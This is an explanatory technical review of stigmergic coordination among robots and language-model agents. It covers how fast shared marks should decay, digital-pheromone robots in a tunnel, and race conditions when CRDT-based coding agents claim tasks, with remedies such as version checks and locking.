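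In the 16-round lever game, the agents still coordinated well when they had only a rough idea of how noisy their partner's information was. Performance fell as the number of agents grew, even without noise, and the researchers could train teams of at most five. Pairs with only one agent trained on varied noise did hardly better than pairs in which both were trained at fixed noise levels, so a designer who wants the benefit of varied-noise training has to retrain the whole team.

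## Coordinating through traces that go stale

Traces let agents coordinate even if they never see the same event. Suppose a robot empties a shelf and leaves a mark there, which a teammate finds an hour later. The teammate can read the mark twice if its sensor is poor, but the mark doesn't create common knowledge, because the robot can't tell who has read it. The mark also describes the shelf as it was an hour ago. If someone has refilled the shelf since, the teammate will wrongly believe it is empty, even after reading the mark correctly.

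Agents that share files or databases face a second problem, because each may be reading its own copy, which can be out of date even when the original is current. Correcting or erasing the mark solves the first problem, but it doesn't help an agent whose copy hasn't received the change.

### The medium, the update and the observation

Paredes García also formalizes the stigmergic loop of acting, observing and responding. The examples here come from a warehouse where robots share a status board.

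- The medium has a state m, here the board, which lists each shelf as open, claimed or done.
- The update U(m, a) gives the new state after action a, such as writing "claimed" next to shelf 4. Each state allows only certain actions.
- The observation Oᵢ(m) is what agent i can see of the medium, such as the entries for its own aisle.
- The activation condition Pᵢ equals 1 if what agent i sees calls for action, and 0 otherwise.
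- The response Rᵢ is the action that agent i then chooses.

If traces fade on their own, a decay operator D acts after every update:

mₜ₊₁ = D(U(mₜ, aₜ)).

For traces that don't fade, D leaves the state as it is.

The definition includes the board but not the shelves. An agent's response depends only on what it sees of the medium, so it responds to a false "open" as it would to a true one. To calculate how much harm stale marks do, a modeller has to add the shelves to the state, as in a Dec-POMDP. The definition also assumes that agents see the medium as it is now, so a modeller has to add late copies to study their effects.

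*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) applies the idea to blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in identical copies. Programs watch the record and act when an entry meets their conditions. Entries never fade, so an expired task still appears open and can attract wasted attempts until someone pays the fee to update its status.

### How fast a mark should fade

Suppose a robot finds a pile of parts and leaves a mark of strength 1. Another robot passes the mark every minute, and visits the pile if the mark's strength is still at least 0.1. Each minute there is a 5% chance that someone clears the pile away. A successful trip scores 1 point and a wasted trip loses 1. On average, the pile lasts long enough for 19 successful trips.

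| Strength lost per minute | Minutes the mark stays readable | Successful trips | Wasted trips | Missed chances | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 10 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 16% | 13 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 21 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 44 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |

A mark should last long enough that it doesn't disappear while the pile is still there, but not so long that robots keep going to an empty spot. The best lifetime is 13 minutes, because after that the pile is more likely to be gone than not. If robots lost 3 points for a wasted trip, the best lifetime would be 5 minutes.

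The answer changes if robots that find parts restore the mark to full strength. A mark that loses 50% per minute then lasts as long as the pile does, so all 19 trips succeed and only 3 more are wasted after the pile is gone. But if robots pass only every five minutes, this mark disappears before the first robot arrives. A renewable mark should therefore outlast the usual gap between visits, but not by much. If robots can also erase marks, the first robot to find the pile gone can prevent further wasted trips, however slowly the mark fades.

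Strength is also an ambiguous guide to age when several robots mark the same place. If marks lose 16% of their strength per minute, four marks left eight minutes ago add up to about the same strength as one new mark.

Models of animals show how a group can get trapped by its own marks. *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (2026) discusses an earlier model of ants choosing between a short and a long path. That model left out evaporation because the scent lasts about 30 minutes, longer than the experiment. As a result, its ants can never leave a path they have settled on. With evaporation, they stay trapped only for a limited time.

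In *From Pheromones to Policies*, Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025) simulated roundworms that mark feeding sites. When the food moved to another site, the swarm followed in 13 of 100 runs. When 10% of the worms ignored the marks but still left their own, the swarm followed in every run. When the marks faded quickly, swarms moved easily even if very few worms ignored them.

The 13% may exaggerate how well marks alone can trap a swarm. In the model's basic formula, a site's attraction is its mark multiplied by its food value, so a site without food should attract no worms. The simulation instead uses a learning rule that replays remembered visits, including those from when the site still had food.

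The evidence that decay helps language-model agents is weaker. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026), agents scheduled meetings by editing a shared timetable. Decay gradually lowered the recorded quality of finished parts so that agents would return to them. The agents solved 29 of 30 problems with decay and 26 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

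### Robots that mark a tunnel

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained simulated robots to use digital pheromones, marks on a virtual map. The robots carry pellets home through a narrow tunnel, where they easily block one another. Each robot receives its own position, direction, recent action, collisions and stage of the job, and its distances to the pellets and home. It detects marks only in neighbouring cells of the map.

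When a robot moves, it records its presence, its stage of the job, whether it is carrying a pellet, and its current action in that cell of the map. The presence value ρ then follows

ρ(t + 1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β,

where α is the share that fades per step and β is the amount that a robot's presence adds. With α = 0.1, for example, the value halves about seven steps after the robot leaves. Aina and Ha say that marks also diffuse, meaning that they spread to nearby cells, but this formula has no term for diffusion. They describe fading only for the presence value. A robot could therefore read that a teammate is carrying a pellet home long after that teammate has left, with only the faded presence value to show that the information is old.

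The table shows pellets delivered per episode. The independent learners train separately without marks, while MAPPO and MADDPG use information from all robots during training.

| Method | 2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 35 |
| MADDPG | 33 | 17 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| MAPPO | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 2 |
| Digital pheromones | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 110 |

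The marks account for only part of the large gaps on the right. Aina and Ha also trained their larger teams with a curriculum, adding one new robot at a time while keeping the trained robots' policies fixed. In a separate comparison, marks without the curriculum helped teams of three and four, but five robots could still get stuck. The map also included the density of robots in the whole tunnel, which a robot waiting at home couldn't work out from neighbouring cells. Deliveries stopped rising after four robots because the larger teams learned to leave some members idle.

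Aina and Ha didn't test late or noisy marks. They acknowledge that their method assumes accurate sensing and that noise may affect real robots. They suggest, among other options for real robots, keeping the map on synchronised servers, which would add delays absent from training.

### Language models that share a document

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested language-model agents that write a program together without exchanging messages. One agent writes an outline with gaps marked "TODO", and up to five others fill the gaps while watching the document change. Each agent works on its own copy of the document, stored as a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which merges edits by fixed rules so that all copies eventually contain the same text.

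The 600 trials covered six small web applications, with 50 sequential and 50 parallel runs of each. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Application | Sequential (seconds) | Parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% |
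| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was 13% slower on average. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to longer programs, since the parallel teams took less time per character in five of the six tasks. The longer programs help the user only if the extra code is useful. A language model that graded the programs gave the parallel versions 25% more points for performance and 8% fewer for code quality, but no person checked its grades.

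The trials don't establish that interdependence between a task's parts caused the slowdowns. Pugachev first classifies the timer, dashboard and visualiser as tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, which fits the slowdowns. But the paper later describes the visualiser as having independent parts and the Markdown editor as highly interdependent. The classification also came from inspecting the finished code, so it wasn't available in advance to predict which tasks would benefit.

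All copies ended up with identical text, but that text could still contain contradictions. Two agents may define the same variable, or one may supply text where the other's code expects a number. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs and estimates that 5 to 10% had conflicts of this kind. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Rates that high can't average 5 to 10%, so these figures may be shares of the conflicts found.

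### Whether two agents can claim the same task

Agents in CodeCRDT claim a task in four steps:

1. The agent looks in its copy for a task that is pending and has no owner.
2. It writes its own name as the owner.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for other agents' updates to arrive.
4. It reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work, and otherwise it looks for another task.

If two agents write their names at about the same time, a fixed rule decides which name all copies will eventually show. Pugachev argues that at most one agent can therefore succeed, but this assumes that the copies already agree when the agents read the entry again. The paper reports a median update time of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds, so about half of all updates take at least as long as the agents wait before reading again.

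Suppose updates take 100 milliseconds. Two agents, A and B, can then both start work.

| Time (milliseconds) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A writes its name |
| 30 | B's copy still shows no owner, so B writes its name |
| 50 | A sees its own name and starts work |
| 80 | B sees its own name and starts work |
| 100 | A's claim reaches B |
| 130 | B's claim reaches A, and both copies now show the same owner |

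The copies disagree for only a fraction of a second, but none of the four steps has the losing agent stop. Agents watch for updates and back off when their edits overlap, which may prevent some duplicate work. Pugachev doesn't report how often two agents claimed the same task, but such double claims could explain some of the duplicate definitions.

Even updates that take 40 milliseconds can cause a double claim. If B writes its name at 30 milliseconds, its claim reaches A at 70, after A has started. If the rule favours B, B starts too. A has to wait long enough for its own claim to reach B, since B may still claim the task until then, and then for B's claim to reach A. If no update takes longer than 200 milliseconds, a wait of 400 is enough.

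Elsewhere, the paper reports that updates take under 10 milliseconds, and that copies agreed within 200 milliseconds in a stress test with five agents. If every update took less than 10 milliseconds, the 50-millisecond wait would be more than enough. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, so its guarantee of one agent per task remains unproven.

Computer scientists have long known about this weakness. In *A Fast Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, Lamport (1987) describes a method by Michael Fischer in which a process also writes its number, waits and reads again. Lamport points out that the wait must be at least as long as the slowest possible memory access, which can take far longer than a typical one, and that some computers have no upper limit on access time.

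A safer method combines the check and the claim in one indivisible step. Paredes García proves that a task never has two owners if agents can claim it only while it is open, each claim changes the status and owner together, and the medium processes actions one at a time. The last condition isn't met when separate copies each accept claims. CodeCRDT already sends its updates through a central server, which could decide claims this way, but agents couldn't claim tasks while the server was down. Agents can still waste effort on failed claims. On a blockchain, several programs may try to claim the same open task, and all but one pay a fee without getting it.

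### Keeping old traces from doing harm

A timestamp lets a reader judge a mark's age and know when to look again, but unlike the delay compensators for moving teammates, it doesn't predict what has changed since. Paredes García shows that agents sometimes need to know a mark's age. Suppose a robot may update a board entry only if the entry is less than ten minutes old. Two boards can show the same text even though the robot may update only one of them, so no rule based on the text alone can reproduce the robot's behaviour. If that behaviour depends only on whether the entry is fresh or stale, one additional bit is enough at any given moment, and the board needn't keep the exact time.

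If traces expire automatically, nobody has to clean them up. In *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, Paredes García recommends building a deadline into each task, and suggests lowering a task's reward as it gets older so that agents gradually become less likely to choose it. CodeCRDT releases a claim after 120 seconds in case its owner has crashed. But the claim also expires if its owner is just slow, so a slow agent may finish a task that another agent has already taken over.

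A second check just before the agent inserts its code would catch many of these cases. Writing code usually takes seconds, so by then any competing claim has probably arrived. The check adds almost no delay, but an agent that finds it has lost the task has wasted the work of writing the code.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that enforces a check like this for files. Every file has a version number, which goes up by one with each change. If an agent reads version 7 of a file and then tries to save an edit, STORM accepts the edit only if the file is still at version 7 and the other files the agent relied on are unchanged. Otherwise, it rejects the edit, shows the agent what has changed, and briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

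A version check can be too strict. If an agent reads that a shelf has room for five crates and wants to add one, it doesn't matter if a teammate has added one in the meantime. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) therefore compares checking for any change with checking the condition the action depends on, in this case whether the shelf still has room.

Checks that run when an agent writes also miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports three failures in which one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it. A second agent had read the first version and passed the case on without writing anything, so it never triggered a check.

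The same work recommends locking an entry before reading it when a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. An agent that can't get the lock drops the task before making another model call on it. *CoAgent* (2026) argues against both making agents wait and discarding their work, because both waste the long computations that make language models expensive. Its system repairs the conflicting parts instead. Locking is easier to justify when an agent that can't get the lock has something else to do, and repair is easier to justify when most of an agent's finished work would still be usable after a conflict.

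Rereading can matter even when nobody has planned for coordination. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were never told they shared a store. With one model, agents instructed to check the workspace again before submitting read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs, but without that instruction they did so in only 1 of 50.
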